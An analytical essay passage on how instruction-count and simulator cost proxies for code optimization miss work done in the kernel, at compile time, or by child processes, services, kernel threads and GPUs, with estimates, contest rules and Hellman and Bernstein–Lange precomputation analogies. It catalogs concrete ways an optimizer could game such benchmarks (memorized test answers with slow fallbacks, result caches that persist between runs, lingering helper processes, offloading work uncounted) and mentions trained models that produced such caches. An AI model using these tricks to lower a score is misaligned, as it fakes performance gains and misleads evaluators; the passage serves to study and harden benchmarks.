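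Small errors can matter in *COFFE* because its main metric, efficient@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct and has a lower instruction count than the best reference solution. An attempt that barely beats the reference counts as much as one that halves the work. If the counter does exclude the kernel, moving a little work there could bring a correct attempt's count below the reference. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* used 692 of the *COFFE* problems in its 2026 evaluation, although it measured time rather than instructions.

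### How large the hidden part is

In *Re: incorrect perf counters* (2016), from the mailing list of the Linux tracing tool SystemTap, a user counted the instructions in a function that printed one line of text. A test program that excluded the kernel and the hypervisor counted 593. SystemTap, which excluded neither, counted between 10,610 and 10,690. A developer suspected that the exclusion flags explained the difference. If so, about 94% of the larger count fell outside user space. SystemTap's own probes also run partly in the kernel, so the roughly 10,000 extra instructions are best read as an upper limit on what the print itself ran outside user space.

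Measurement tools often add kernel work of their own. If a program starts and stops its counter through a system call, a count that includes kernel work will include part of that call. *When Can You Trust Your Hardware Counters* compares this method with reading the counter directly from user space, on two Intel processors and one from AMD. The tests ran with Linux's default protections against the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws. These can slow every entry to the kernel, so the time a system call takes depends on the machine's configuration as well as its processor.

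A program can also run more slowly after a system call returns. In their 2010 FlexSC study, Soares and Stumm found that a program on an Intel Core i7 could need up to 14,000 cycles to regain its earlier speed, because the kernel had displaced its data from the caches and other processor structures. That figure is old and describes a bad case. A user-only cycle count would include some of this slowdown, since the program spends the extra cycles in user space, but a user-only instruction count would include none, because the program executes the same instructions.

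A page fault occurs when a program touches a page that has no physical memory yet. The kernel finds a free page, clears it, records it in the page table and lets the program try again. The empty C program from the start of this section had 44 page faults and executed about 527,000 kernel instructions. That averages about 12,000 instructions per fault, but most of them probably went into creating and loading the process. A more realistic estimate for a simple fault is one or two thousand cycles, including clearing the page.

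The kernel's share of the work varies widely between programs. In the empty C program, it was about 82% of all instructions. In *Counting CPU Instructions in Python*, a one-line Python script that printed "Hello" executed 45.7 million user-space instructions, most of them to start and stop Python itself. The script spent 25.8 milliseconds of processor time in user space and 4.3 in the kernel, so the kernel's share of the time was 14%. Both programs are very short, so the kernel's start-up work makes up a larger share than it would in a long calculation, where the share can be close to zero.

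### Fresh memory in every round

The earlier example of zeroed memory also works on a real machine, where the kernel's work takes time. As before, one version clears the same one-megabyte array in each of 100 rounds, with 32,768 stores per round, and the other maps a new array each round. The second version now also returns the old array to the kernel. In both versions, each round includes 50,000 instructions of other work that touches all 256 pages of the array.

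The last two columns below are estimates. They assume a 3 GHz processor that needs two cycles for each clearing store and executes two instructions per cycle for other work. They also assume that each pair of calls to map and unmap the array takes 10,000 kernel instructions and 10,000 cycles, and that each page takes another 1,000 kernel instructions and 2,000 cycles for the fault, the clearing and the eventual release of the page. The user-space count includes 50 instructions for each pair of calls.

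| | User-space instructions | Kernel instructions (estimate) | Elapsed time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear one array | 8.3 million | 0.3 million | 3.2 ms |
| Map a new array each round | 5.0 million | 26.6 million | 18.2 ms |

A user-only instruction count makes the second version look 1.65 times as fast, but it takes almost six times as long. CodSpeed's formula would probably also rank the second version as faster, since all its terms come from user space.

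Adding the kernel's instructions would correct the ranking but still understate the difference, with 31.6 million instructions against 8.5 million, a ratio of 3.7. This is partly because an instruction count gives too little weight to some kernel work. On many recent processors, for example, Linux clears a whole page with a single instruction.

The same edit can speed up a program that touches only a few of the pages, because untouched pages cause no faults. A round that uses 10 of the 256 pages takes about 30,000 cycles of kernel work, compared with about 65,500 cycles to clear the whole array. By these estimates, mapping new memory is faster when a round touches fewer than about 28 pages. The user-only count falls by the same 32,700 or so instructions per round whether the program touches 10 pages or all of them, so a model trained on that count would learn to make the edit everywhere,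 including where it slows the program down.

A real kernel also offers more services than gem5's emulation does. Calls such as `sendfile` and `copy_file_range` stop a gem5 simulation but work normally on a real kernel. Through Linux's AF_ALG interface, a program can even have the kernel hash or encrypt data. If a program hashed a large file this way, a user-only count would include almost none of the hashing. A sandbox could block AF_ALG, but it couldn't block every kernel service, because ordinary programs need file access and memory.

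### The case for leaving the kernel out

User-only counts are useful because they isolate the code that a programmer wrote and repeat almost exactly. In the 100-run test of the empty C program, perf measured a variation of 0.18% with the kernel included and 0.00% without it.

User-space instruction counts were also stable for a much larger program, the Rust compiler. *Hardware performance counter support (via rdpmc)* compares ways of measuring individual steps of compilation. For the ten largest steps, wall-clock time varied by about 5% to 7% between runs, while user-space instruction counts varied by at most 0.00004%. Much of the remaining variation came from interrupts, each of which seemed to add one instruction to the count. With interrupts subtracted, the count for the largest step, about 17 billion instructions, varied by 4.5 instructions in either direction.

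A user-only count leaves out the kernel's instructions, but some of the kernel's decisions still affect it. Linux normally places a program's memory at random addresses for security, and with this feature on, the compiler's count varied by about 2.5 million instructions out of 43 billion. Even the number of digits in the process's ID affected the count, because the ID was part of a file name and so changed the size of a memory allocation.

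Developers need this precision to detect small gains. In *Sightglass benchmarks* (Schneidereit, 2020), a discussion among Cranelift compiler developers, Julian Seward recalled tuning one component through changes of about 1% in instruction count and said he could not have done it using run times alone. Others in the discussion had seen the count fall while elapsed time rose, or stay the same while time doubled. Their examples involved instructions that took more processor time than the count reflects, not work done in the kernel. For training, Feng and colleagues chose instruction counts partly to avoid the effects of operating-system scheduling.

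User-only counting only partly isolates what the programmer controls. It leaves out disk response times and other activity on the machine, which the programmer can't control, but it also leaves out kernel work that depends on the programmer's choices, such as how many system calls to make, how much data to move with each one and how often to request new memory. CodSpeed's objection that system calls are variable is a good reason to leave out their duration. It is a weaker reason to ignore the calls entirely, because the number of calls is often as repeatable as the user-space count.

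Leaving out kernel work hardly matters for compute-heavy programs. In *perf overcounting simple cpu bound loop mysterious kernel work*, a programmer ran a simple loop that should have executed 40 billion instructions. The perf tool counted about 4.9 million more, or 0.012%, and separate counts showed that the extra instructions ran in the kernel. The surplus grew in proportion to the running time, which is consistent with regular timer interrupts causing it. The program's code did not trigger any of that work, so the user-only count was the better measure of the loop.

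Programs that do a lot of input are less predictable. Importing Seaborn, a Python plotting library, takes about 2 billion instructions, and *Tracing System Calls in Python* found that the import makes about 20,000 system calls, mostly to look up and read files. If each call took 5,000 kernel instructions, half of SystemTap's upper limit for a print, the total would be 100 million, or only 5% of the import's instruction count. Waiting for a slow disk could add much more to the elapsed time.

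The amount of kernel work depends more on how a program reads its input than on how much it reads. Suppose a program executes 100 million user-space instructions to parse a 10-megabyte file. If it reads the file in 64-kilobyte blocks, it makes 160 system calls, and the kernel executes perhaps a million instructions. If it reads 16 bytes at a time, it makes 655,360 calls. At an estimated 30 user-space and 1,000 kernel instructions per call, the second version executes 7.7 times as many instructions in total, but a user-only count would be only 20% higher.

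## Computation done before the count begins

A user-only count excludes the work the kernel does during the run. Precomputation, the last term of the cost formula, finishes before the run starts.

### Four ways to compute early

In C++, marking a function `constexpr` lets the compiler evaluate it during compilation if its arguments are constants. If such a function fills an array in a loop, the compiler can run the loop and put the finished array in the executable.

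A loop that never ends would hang the compiler, so compilers set limits. GCC's *Options Controlling C++ Dialect* lists default limits of 262,144 iterations for any one loop and 33,554,432 operations for any one evaluation. The second limit catches nested loops that each stay under the first. GCC also has an option to treat suitable inline functions as `constexpr` even if the programmer didn't mark them. Using it can move work from run time to compile time, which lowers a program's count without changing its source code.

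A programmer can also compute a table separately and paste the numbers into the source as constants. A build script automates this by running before the compiler and writing a source or data file for the program to use. The script can be any program, so the compiler's limits don't apply to it. Anthropic's performance exercise on a simulated machine, which a later section covers, has this kind of build phase.

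The test harness may leave some of the program's code out of the measurement. In Python, importing a module runs all of its top-level code. If a harness imports a solution, starts the counter and then calls the solution's main function, building a table at the top of the file adds nothing to the count. Tools that count a marked block of code, such as Cirron, also miss anything that runs before the block.

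### A table of factorials

The factorial program from PIE shows how much computation can move to before the count begins. In the code that Shypula and colleagues print, the slower version fills its array of 100,005 numbers with 100,003 multiplications, each followed by a remainder operation. The faster version, which their model wrote, multiplies only up to N, the number in the input.

A hypothetical third version keeps the array but fills it at compile time. The loop has about 100,000 iterations and, at perhaps 20 operations per iteration, needs 2 million operations. Both counts are well under GCC's limits. At run time, the program only reads N, looks up one entry and prints it. Each entry takes eight bytes, so the executable grows by about 800 kB. Most runs touch only one or two of the table's 196 pages, which keeps the page faults described earlier to a minimum.

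If each multiplication with its remainder takes 15 cycles and a lookup in main memory takes 200, the original program needs 1.5 million cycles, the model's version needs 15 × N, and the third version needs 200. These counts leave out start-up, input and output, which are the same in all three versions. When N is 50,000, the third version is 3,750 times as fast as the model's version at this part of the job, as measured by the proxy.

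The compiler's work is missing from that comparison. Including it gives

cost per run = (precomputation ÷ number of runs) + lookup

and the table pays once

number of runs > precomputation ÷ (cost per run without the table − lookup)

A compiler evaluates a `constexpr` loop by interpreting it, which is much slower than running machine code. If each step takes 1,500 cycles, a hundred times as long as in machine code, building the precomputed table takes about 150 million cycles. The table below compares this version with the one that multiplies up to N.

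| Typical N | Cycles per run without the table | Runs needed before the table pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | never |
| 100 | 1,500 | 115,385 |
| 50,000 | 750,000 | 201 |
| 100,000 | 1,500,000 | 101 |

Over the 104 test cases of a typical PIE test problem, with an average N of 50,000, the model's version would use 78 million cycles. The compile-time table looks 3,750 times as fast, but it would use 150 million cycles, almost twice as many, with nearly all of them spent in the compiler.

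The number of runs needed to justify the table also depends on how it is built. A build script written in C++ could fill it at full speed in about 1.5 million cycles. Not counting the time to compile the script and the finished table, the table would then save more cycles than it took to build after three runs instead of 201. Whether it is worth building depends on how often people will use the program, which a benchmark doesn't measure. A table in a widely used library may serve billions of runs, while a contest program may never run again after judging.

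### Complete tables, memorized answers and kept results

The factorial table covers every N that the program accepts, so it gives the right answer for any permitted input, and its speed doesn't depend on which inputs the testers chose. A complete table like this is sound engineering if the program will run often enough.

A table can instead hold memorized answers for only the inputs in the test set. With 104 tests, it needs 104 pairs of N and answer, or about 2 kB of source text. For any other N, the program might print a zero, which is wrong, or fall back on the slow loop. The version with the fallback is harder to catch because it gives correct answers on every input and is fast only on the ones in the test set.

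The *Contest Rules* (2025) of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, provide a useful test for telling these tables apart. Contestants may not reverse-engineer the test data and build solutions around it, but a solution breaks this rule only if it would solve significantly fewer cases on an equivalent set of tests, such as one generated from a different random seed. A complete table passes this test however its author produced it, while a program that stores only the known answers and prints zero for everything else fails.

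The fallback version fails only if the slow loop exceeds the contest's time limit. That rule is reasonable for the IOI, which scores solutions by whether they finish in time. A benchmark that rewards speed would need to measure both speed and correctness on the new inputs.

A program can also keep results from earlier runs, for example by writing each answer to a file and checking that file before computing a new one. Web servers do this constantly, and it works well when users repeat their requests and the old answers are still valid. In the break-even formula, the number of runs becomes the number of times the same input comes up.

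Testers may repeat a program in a benchmark only to get a stable measurement. Optimo, the optimizer described earlier, runs each program twelve times and averages the middle ten. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds on its first run, when it saves its answer to a file, and 0.1 milliseconds on each of the other eleven, when it reads the answer back. The average of all twelve runs is 8.4 milliseconds, but the average of the middle ten is 0.1 milliseconds because the slow first run is dropped. If files persisted between runs, averaging the middle ten, which is meant to reduce noise, would discard the only run that computed the answer. A later section describes trained models that have produced result caches like this.

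The proxy scores all three programs about the same because each run looks up a stored number and prints it. The count does not depend on who computed the number, when, or how many other inputs the table covers.

### What becomes cheap when precomputation is free

Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades, because an attacker can prepare for years before intercepting a message. To find a secret key among N possible keys, an attacker can try every key, which takes N operations and almost no memory. Alternatively, the attacker can encrypt one known message under every key in advance and store the results, which takes N words of memory and a single lookup per attack. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method that takes fewer operations per attack than the first approach and less memory than the second.

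1. Define a function that takes a key, encrypts a fixed message with it and shortens the result to the length of a key. The output can then serve as the next key, so the function can run over and over.
2. Before the attack, pick m random starting keys and apply the function t times to each, which gives m chains of t steps. Store only the first and last key of each chain.
3. Repeat this with slightly different functions until there are about t tables.
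4. During the attack, take the intercepted ciphertext, shorten it the same way and keep applying the function until the result matches the end of a stored chain. Then rebuild that chain from its start. The secret key should be the entry just before the intercepted value.

The tables take M = mt words of memory, and an attack takes T = t² operations, up to t steps in each of t tables. To cover most of the keys without too much overlap between chains, the attacker chooses m and t so that mt² = N. Together these give

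T × M² = N²

With a million possible keys and m = t = 100, the attack needs 10,000 operations and 10,000 words of memory. Chains sometimes merge, so the tables miss some keys. Hellman tested the method on a version of the DES cipher reduced to 1,024 keys, and 20 small tables covered 81.3% of them.

Building the tables takes about N operations, as many as trying every key once, and the formula leaves them out. Hellman acknowledged this and added that the precomputation must not be excessive in practice. For full DES, he proposed a machine costing about $4 million that would spend roughly a year building the tables and then find 100 keys a day. If the machine ran at full load for five years, each key would cost about $25 in parts, compared with about $5,000 for an exhaustive search. If there were only 800 keys to find, the machine alone would cost $5,000 per key.

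In later work, Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* halved the number of calculations in the attack itself, the part included in the formula. Amirazizi and Hellman's *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* (1988) showed that the usual trade-offs have no advantage over exhaustive search as the problem grows, and proposed alternatives that account for the cost of the machine.

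*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) is the most thorough study of precomputation that is left out of the count. Cryptographers commonly say that a system has 128-bit security if no attack can break it in fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps. The standard definitions count the steps needed to run an attack but not the steps needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange showed that, under those definitions, several widely used systems have less than 128-bit security.

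One example is P-256, a standard elliptic curve used for digital signatures. The usual attack takes random walks among the points of the curve until two of them meet, which needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who had already stored the ends of enough walks would need only about 2⁸⁶ steps to start a new walk from the target and run into an old one. But preparing those stored walks takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, some four trillion times as many as the usual attack. Bernstein and Lange stress that nobody could carry this out and that users have nothing to worry about. The problem is with the definition, which rates an impossible attack as needing far fewer steps than the best realistic one.

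Counting the size of the program as well as its running time does not fix this. A 1994 definition counted only running time, so a giant table of every AES key would have "broken" that cipher with one lookup. A later version added the program's length to the running time. This rules out the giant table but not the attack on P-256, whose table is no larger than its running time.

The same thing happens on a small scale with the factorial program. Suppose a benchmark added one cycle to the count for every byte of stored table. The full table would add about 800,000 cycles, so that program would have a higher count than the version that multiplies up to N, which averages 750,000. But a program could store only every 327th factorial and multiply up from the nearest one below N. Its table takes 2,448 bytes, and it does 163 multiplications on average. Including the lookup, the total is about 5,100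 cycles. By this count the program is still 147 times as fast as the loop, even though someone has to compute nearly all of the 100,000 factorials to make the smaller table.

Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes to the definition. One is to multiply the running time by the area of the chip. Memory takes up area, so an enormous table increases the product even if the program reads it only once, and precomputation gives no benefit against P-256 under this measure. The other is to count the work of finding the attack, measured by the resources a second program would need to print it. The second program has to be small, because otherwise it could contain a copy of the attack.

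The second idea works well for code optimization. A few lines of C++ can print the factorial table in about 1.5 million cycles, so it is fair to count the table as that many cycles. A formula such as N(N+1)/2 for the sum of the first N numbers is so short that printing it takes almost no cycles, which also seems right, since nobody wants to penalize a clever formula. The method does not help with memorized answers, because the small program can simply contain a list of 104 known answers, and only new test inputs will expose it.

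Precomputation is sometimes ignored on the grounds that it can be spread over many uses. Sharing it this way is legitimate, but each use's share has to be calculated with a realistic number of uses. Bernstein and Lange calculate that if an attacker used the P-256 tables on 2⁴⁰ targets (about a trillion), each target's share of the precomputation would still be 2¹³⁰ steps, more than the usual attack takes.

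Bernstein and Lange argue that underestimating an attacker's costs can leave users less secure, even though some defend it as cautious. The error differs from one system to another, so a user who relies on the faulty numbers may strengthen the wrong part of a system. A cost proxy that ignores precomputation has the same problem, because precomputation helps some programs far more than others. A program that accepts only 100,000 possible inputs can replace nearly all its work with a table, while one that sorts a million arbitrary numbers cannot. Leaving precomputation out of the count therefore changes how programs rank as well as how fast they appear.

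The analogy with code optimization is limited because an optimizer can only use a table that it can produce, while the attacks in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* exist mathematically but nobody can find them. A language model that wrote out the 100,005 factorials itself would have to output nearly a million digits without a mistake. With `constexpr`, it only has to write a short loop, and the compiler computes the table.

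### What the rules of benchmarks and contests allow

AlgoTune is a benchmark in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a reference program to make it faster. *RL4RLA* (2026), which compares its own method of discovering linear-algebra algorithms with AlgoTune, reports that the rewritten program must give correct output on held-out tests, whose inputs were not used during development. A list of known answers would therefore fail. One task built for *RL4RLA* takes a 10,000-by-50 matrix as input, and no table could cover every possible input.

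A program for such a task could still do any work in advance that does not depend on the matrix, such as compiling its own code or building a table of constants. This work affects the score only if the timer covers compilation and set-up. Held-out tests do not reveal it, because the prepared program works equally well on new inputs.

Programming contests have dealt with these issues for longer, and they mostly set limits instead of counting precomputation. The IOI allows at most 50 KiB of source code, ten seconds of compilation and 512 MiB of memory for the compiler. *Judging Notes*, the rules for a 2025 regional round of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in Japan, allows 256 KB, 30 seconds and 2 GB.

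A limit on source size blocks long tables that someone has typed or pasted in. The full factorial table would take about 989 kB as ordinary text, too much for either contest. But under the IOI limit, a contestant could include every twentieth factorial in about 49 kB, leaving nearly 2 kB for the rest of the program. The program would then need at most 19 multiplications instead of up to 100,000. The limit also restricts complete tables more than memorized answers, since 104 known answers need only about 2 kB.

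A limit on source size has almost no effect on tables that the compiler builds, because a few lines of code can produce a very large table. On the contest site Codeforces, the user estoy-re-sebado submitted a program of about 1.2 kB that compiled to 34,657,593 bytes, just over the site's maximum of 33,554,432. The user had not intended any heavy computation at compile time. A compiled file of the maximum size could hold about 40 copies of the factorial table.

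The limit on compilation time restricts what the compiler can build, but the count leaves out any work the compiler finishes within ten or thirty seconds. GCC's own limits are less restrictive than they seem, because the limit on operations applies to each evaluation separately and a programmer can split a large table into several constants. The contest site AtCoder removes most of this obstacle by raising GCC's limits on loops, operations and nesting depth to 2,147,483,647 each.

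Both contests also forbid programs from opening files, so a program cannot save results on disk for a later run. The different rules apply to the factorial problem as follows.

| Rule | Stops a full table typed into the source? | Stops a full table built by the compiler? | Stops a list of known answers? | Stops results kept in a file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 KiB of source code | Yes | No | No | No |
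| Ten seconds of compilation | No | Only if building it is slow | No | No |
| 32 MiB compiled file | No | No | No | No |
| No access to files | No | No | No | Yes |
| Speed and correctness measured on new inputs | No | No | Yes | Yes, if each input runs once |

None of these rules depends on how often a program will run. If building a table at compile time takes as much computation as the table saves over 200 runs, the table gets the same score whether the program will run twice or a billion times.

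## Work done by other processes, threads and devices

A precomputed table moves work to before the count begins. Work done during the count can also go uncounted if something other than the measured program does it. The third term of the cost formula covers this work.

A count leaves out work done outside the unit it covers, so the amount it misses depends on that unit. The smallest unit is a thread, a single sequence of instructions within a process. A process can have many threads, which share its memory and can run on several processor cores at once. Larger units are the whole process, the process together with its children (the processes it has started), and a control group, or cgroup, a set of processes that Linux measures and limits together. The largest unit is everything that runs on the machine's processors.

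| Who does the work | Count of one thread | Count of one process | Count of a process and the children it waited for | Count of a control group | Count of all processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another thread of the process | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child that the process waits for | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child that it does not wait for | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A service that was already running | No | No | No | Only if it is in the group | Yes |
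| A kernel worker thread | No | No | No | Usually not | Yes, if the count includes the kernel |
| A GPU | No | No | No | No | No |

Counting across the whole system captures the most work, but it also includes background tasks and other people's programs, so the count isn't repeatable. Most tools cover less than the whole system by default, and their defaults differ.

### Children that nobody waited for

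Linux programs often measure processor time with `getrusage`, a system call that returns the time spent in user space and in the kernel. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrusage(2)*, it can report on one thread, the whole process, or the process's children. The figure for children covers only those that have ended and that the parent has waited for, meaning it made a system call to collect their exit status. A grandchild's time counts only if every process in between also waited. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *getrusage(3p)* has the same rule for children, so it isn't specific to Linux.

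Suppose a program uses one second of CPU time and its child uses nine. The times reported for the program and its children add up to ten seconds if the program waits for the child, but only one second if it takes the child's answer, kills the child and exits without waiting. The child's time is also left out if the parent ignores SIGCHLD, the signal sent when a child ends. Linux versions before 2.6.9 counted the time in that case, although POSIX prohibits it.

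*Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) describes a case from SV-COMP, a competition for tools that check software for errors. The competition limits each tool's processor time. In 2013, the first measurements of that time for one tool, which combined several analyses, were far too low, and the organizers discovered this only by chance. The tool had to be patched to wait for its child processes, and the benchmarks had to be rerun.

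This was an accident, and Beyer and colleagues explain how easily it happens. A checking tool may start a separate solver as a child process, exchange messages with it and terminate it at the end without waiting for it. Another tool may run several analyses side by side and exit as soon as one succeeds. In both cases, the measurement can miss a large share of the processor time. In the organizers' experience, developers of complex tools do not always know how their tools start child processes.

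The 2013 incident is good evidence that competent people can miss the gap, but the paper does not state how large the error was, and its controlled experiments concern a different problem, the effect of sharing hardware between runs. In principle the gap has no upper limit, since a parent process can hand nearly all of its work to its children.

Limits on processor time have the same weakness. The common `ulimit` command sets a limit for each process separately, so a program with a ten-second limit could start eight child processes and use 80 seconds more. In their July 2026 slides, *Reliable Benchmarking*, Wendler, Beyer and Löwe still advise against both `ulimit` and the `time` command, which can miss the processor time of subprocesses.

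### Counters and Valgrind

A hardware counter on Linux normally counts events in only one thread. The Linux man-pages' *perf_event_open(2)* lists a setting called `inherit`, which extends the count to children, and another, `inherit_thread`, which limits the extension to new threads of the same process. The perf command turns inheritance on by default, but a benchmark that opens its own counter has to turn it on explicitly.

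Inheritance applies only to threads and processes created after the counter was opened. If a test harness loads a solution, lets it start a pool of worker threads and then opens the counter, the counter won't include the workers. The main thread can then hand them jobs during the measured run, and the count will include the instructions or cycles it uses to hand over the jobs, but not those the workers use to run them.

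Valgrind counts all the threads of a process but, by default, not the other programs that the process starts. On Linux, a process usually starts another program by calling `fork`, which copies the process. The copy then calls `exec`, which replaces its program with the new one. Valgrind follows the copy but stops at `exec` unless the `--trace-children` option is set. Valgrind's documentation calls this option "arguably badly named" because it affects only what happens at `exec`.

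If a Python program runs a compiled helper as a subprocess, Cachegrind by default counts Python's instructions and none of the helper's. Adding the option `--trace-children=yes` may not be enough to fix a benchmark, because Cachegrind writes a separate result file for each process, and a script that reads only the first file will still miss the helper.

When a shell script launches a program, the default can also cause someone to measure the shell instead of the program. The Valgrind manual recommends running the tool on the real executable to avoid this.

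### Threads and processes in gem5

gem5's syscall-emulation mode has no operating system to share a processor among several threads. Instead, each thread or process occupies its own thread context, the part of a simulated core that holds one thread's registers and state. A basic simulated core has one context.

When a program uses `clone` or a related system call to create a thread or child process, gem5 looks for an unused context and returns an error if there is none. A program simulated on a single one-context core therefore can't hand work to a second thread. A rewrite that tries to will fail its tests unless it handles the error and does the work in its existing thread.

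If there is a spare core, the new thread runs on it. gem5 simulates the thread's instructions in full and includes them in that core's statistics. Whether they affect the score depends on which figure the researcher uses. Suppose two cores each work for a million cycles at the same time. The simulated clock is common to all cores, so it advances by one million cycles. Adding up the two cores' busy cycles gives two million, and reading only the first core's statistics gives one million.

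gem5 is stricter than `getrusage` in one respect. When a thread ends, gem5 stops the simulation only if no other context is still running. If a parent exits before its child, the simulated clock keeps going until the child finishes. After a `vfork`, a variant of `fork` that pauses the parent, gem5 suspends the parent's context until the child exits. The parent executes no instructions during that time, but simulated time still passes.

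In full-system mode, the simulated Linux kernel shares the cores among the threads, so eight threads taking turns on one core need about as much simulated time as one thread doing all the work.

### Why waiting costs so little

Suppose a program requests a result from another process and calls `read` to receive it through a pipe. If the pipe is empty, the kernel marks the program as asleep, saves its registers and gives the processor to something else. Linux also stops the program's hardware counters and saves their values. When the other process writes the result, the kernel marks the program as ready and restores its registers and counters, and `read` returns.

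A process that runs for two seconds on a 3 GHz processor uses six billion cycles. A program waiting for its answer might execute 50 instructions in user space and a few thousand in the kernel, and about the same number if the answer took two hours. Elapsed time includes the whole wait, while processor time from `getrusage` includes only the time when the waiting program is running.

One clue in `getrusage`'s output is the number of times a process gave up the processor voluntarily, which usually means it was waiting for something. But a wait counts the same whether it was for another process's computation or for a disk, and however long it lasted.

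Waiting in a loop adds to the count, so a model rewarded for a low count would learn to write programs that sleep instead. This is usually good practice, since a sleeping program leaves the processor free for others. But getting the answer from another process also adds almost nothing to the count.

### Services, kernel threads and GPUs

Child processes are the easiest helpers to trace because Linux records which process started them. A service that was already running has no such link to the program. If a program sends ten million records to a database server and asks for them in sorted order, the server does the sorting. The server is not the program's child, so neither counter inheritance nor waiting for child processes adds its work to the program's count. Programs often use databases this way, but the lower count doesn't mean that the sorting took less work.

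A benchmark can block access to such services, but a program might create its own by starting a child process that survives the first test. The child could keep a large table in memory and answer the later tests, which combines work by another process with the stored results described in the previous section. Beyer and colleagues require a benchmarking system to terminate every child process after each run, because a leftover process can use processor time and memory during later runs. Finding every child process is difficult because a process can detach itself from its parent and change its process group.

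A tool with network access could offload work to a remote server, so Beyer and colleagues disallow external communication during a run. gem5's syscall-emulation mode needs the same precaution because its handlers for network sockets pass requests to the host. A service on the host could then compute an answer using instructions that gem5 never simulates.

A hardware counter that is attached to a program and set to include the kernel still misses work that kernel worker threads do for the program. When a program writes to a file, the kernel normally copies the data into its own memory and lets the program continue. A kernel thread writes the data to disk later. The counter includes the copying, which happens during the program's system call, but misses the later work of writing to disk, because a different thread does it.

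GPUs and other accelerators execute their own instructions, which the main processor's counters do not cover. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 128 billion additions and multiplications. If a GPU does this, the main processor only has to send the data, start the job and collect the result. Elapsed time is a fair measure of the delay if the timer stops after the GPU finishes. Measuring the total work is harder because it requires converting GPU operations and processor cycles into a common unit, such as energy or rental price.

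Beyer and colleagues exclude GPUs from their method partly because these devices vary widely and have no common interface for measurement. Even a timer on the GPU may cover only one stream, which is a queue of jobs, and miss jobs in another. A later section describes trained models that used extra streams, as well as an incident with extra cores on Anthropic's simulated machine.

### What control groups miss

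Measuring a control group avoids missing child processes, because Linux adds up the processor time of all the group's processes, whether or not their parents waited for them. Every new process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even if it detaches from the parent or changes its process group. A process can leave only through a special part of the file system, and an administrator can block that route.

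Even so, work that a program causes can end up outside its control group. Gao, Gu and colleagues, in *Houdini's Escape* (2019), tested this with Docker, a widely used system that runs programs in containers and limits them with control groups. They compared the processor use of the whole machine with the use Docker reported for the container, on a desktop computer with 12 logical cores and an Amazon server with 36.

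In the most extreme test, events in the container led the kernel to start helper programs on the host. On the desktop, the container appeared to be using about a twentieth of one core while the machine was using more than ten, so the machine's total processor use was about 207 times the container's reported use. On the Amazon server, the ratio was about 192. In other tests, work passed to Docker's management processes and to kernel threads came to about three times the container's limit, and events recorded by the host's logging service caused 5% to 20% extra processor use.

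Linux charges work according to what carries it out, regardless of what caused it. A process inherits the control group of whatever started it, which is why control groups work for ordinary children. The same rule puts a helper started by a kernel thread in the root group, at the top of the hierarchy, because kernel threads belong to that group. The logging service has its own group. When the kernel handles certain interrupts, it charges the time to no group.

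Gao and colleagues were looking for the worst case when they obtained the figure of 207, and the helper programs did nothing toward any result that the container needed. By the definition used here, most of that activity is not uncounted work, because a program can produce its answer without it. The experiment shows that a control group's total can be far too low, but not that a program could get 207 times its allowance in useful computation. The delayed disk writes come closer to uncounted work, since a program that saves a file needs them.

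The tests also used old software, Linux 4.15 and 4.20 with a 2018 version of Docker. Gao reports in a later project summary, *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, that container developers have fixed multiple vulnerabilities. Fixing individual cases does not change the general rule that Linux charges the group of the process doing the work.

### Eight threads in an eighth of the time

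In the cases so far, moving work to another process, thread or device has mostly hidden its cost. Parallel programs are harder to judge because they can bring a real benefit without reducing the work.

Suppose a program executes eight billion instructions in eight seconds on one core. One rewrite divides the work evenly among eight threads, including the original main thread, and finishes in one second on eight cores. Another rewrite gives the work to eight child processes, while the parent only waits for them to end. The results below for each measure exclude the small overhead of starting and coordinating the threads and processes. The gem5 results are for nine simulated cores, each as fast as a real one.

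| Measure | One thread | Eight threads | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Processor time of the main process | 8 s | 8 s | Almost 0 |
| Processor time including waited-for children | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Instructions in the main thread | 8 billion | 1 billion | Almost 0 |
| Instructions with inheritance | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Instructions in Cachegrind's file for the main process | 8 billion | 8 billion | Almost 0 |
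| Simulated time in gem5 | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s |

If the aim is low delay, elapsed time is the right measure, and by that measure both rewrites are eight times as fast. A count with inheritance shows no improvement, so training on it would not reward a model for writing parallel code.

Neither rewrite reduces computation, because the machine still executes the same eight billion instructions. If the aim is less computation, rewarding the shorter elapsed time would give the optimizer credit for work it only moved.

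A count of the main thread's instructions is the wrong measure of both delay and total work. With eight threads, it happens to agree with elapsed time because the main thread does an eighth of the work. But with eight child processes, if the parent executes 100,000 instructions, the count falls by a factor of 80,000, while the delay falls by a factor of eight and the total work stays the same.

Real parallel programs rarely divide their work so cleanly, and hardware experiments by Beyer and colleagues give some idea of the losses. They ran a software checker on 2,414 C programs, using one core for each run. The set took 16 hours of processor time with one run at a time, and 20 hours with eight at a time on separate cores of the same processor. This increase, 22% before rounding, occurred because the runs competed for cache space and memory access. When pairs of runs shared a single physical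 core, the total was 25 hours.

These were independent runs of one program on one machine, so the percentages won't carry over exactly to eight cooperating threads. If the 22% did apply, the eight-thread version would take 1.22 seconds instead of one, and its processor time would rise from 8 seconds to almost 9.8. The loss would probably not show up in the instruction count. In a related test, Beyer and colleagues spread the runs over two processors instead of one. This increased processor time by up to 14% but hardly changed the number of executed instructions, and they never found the cause.

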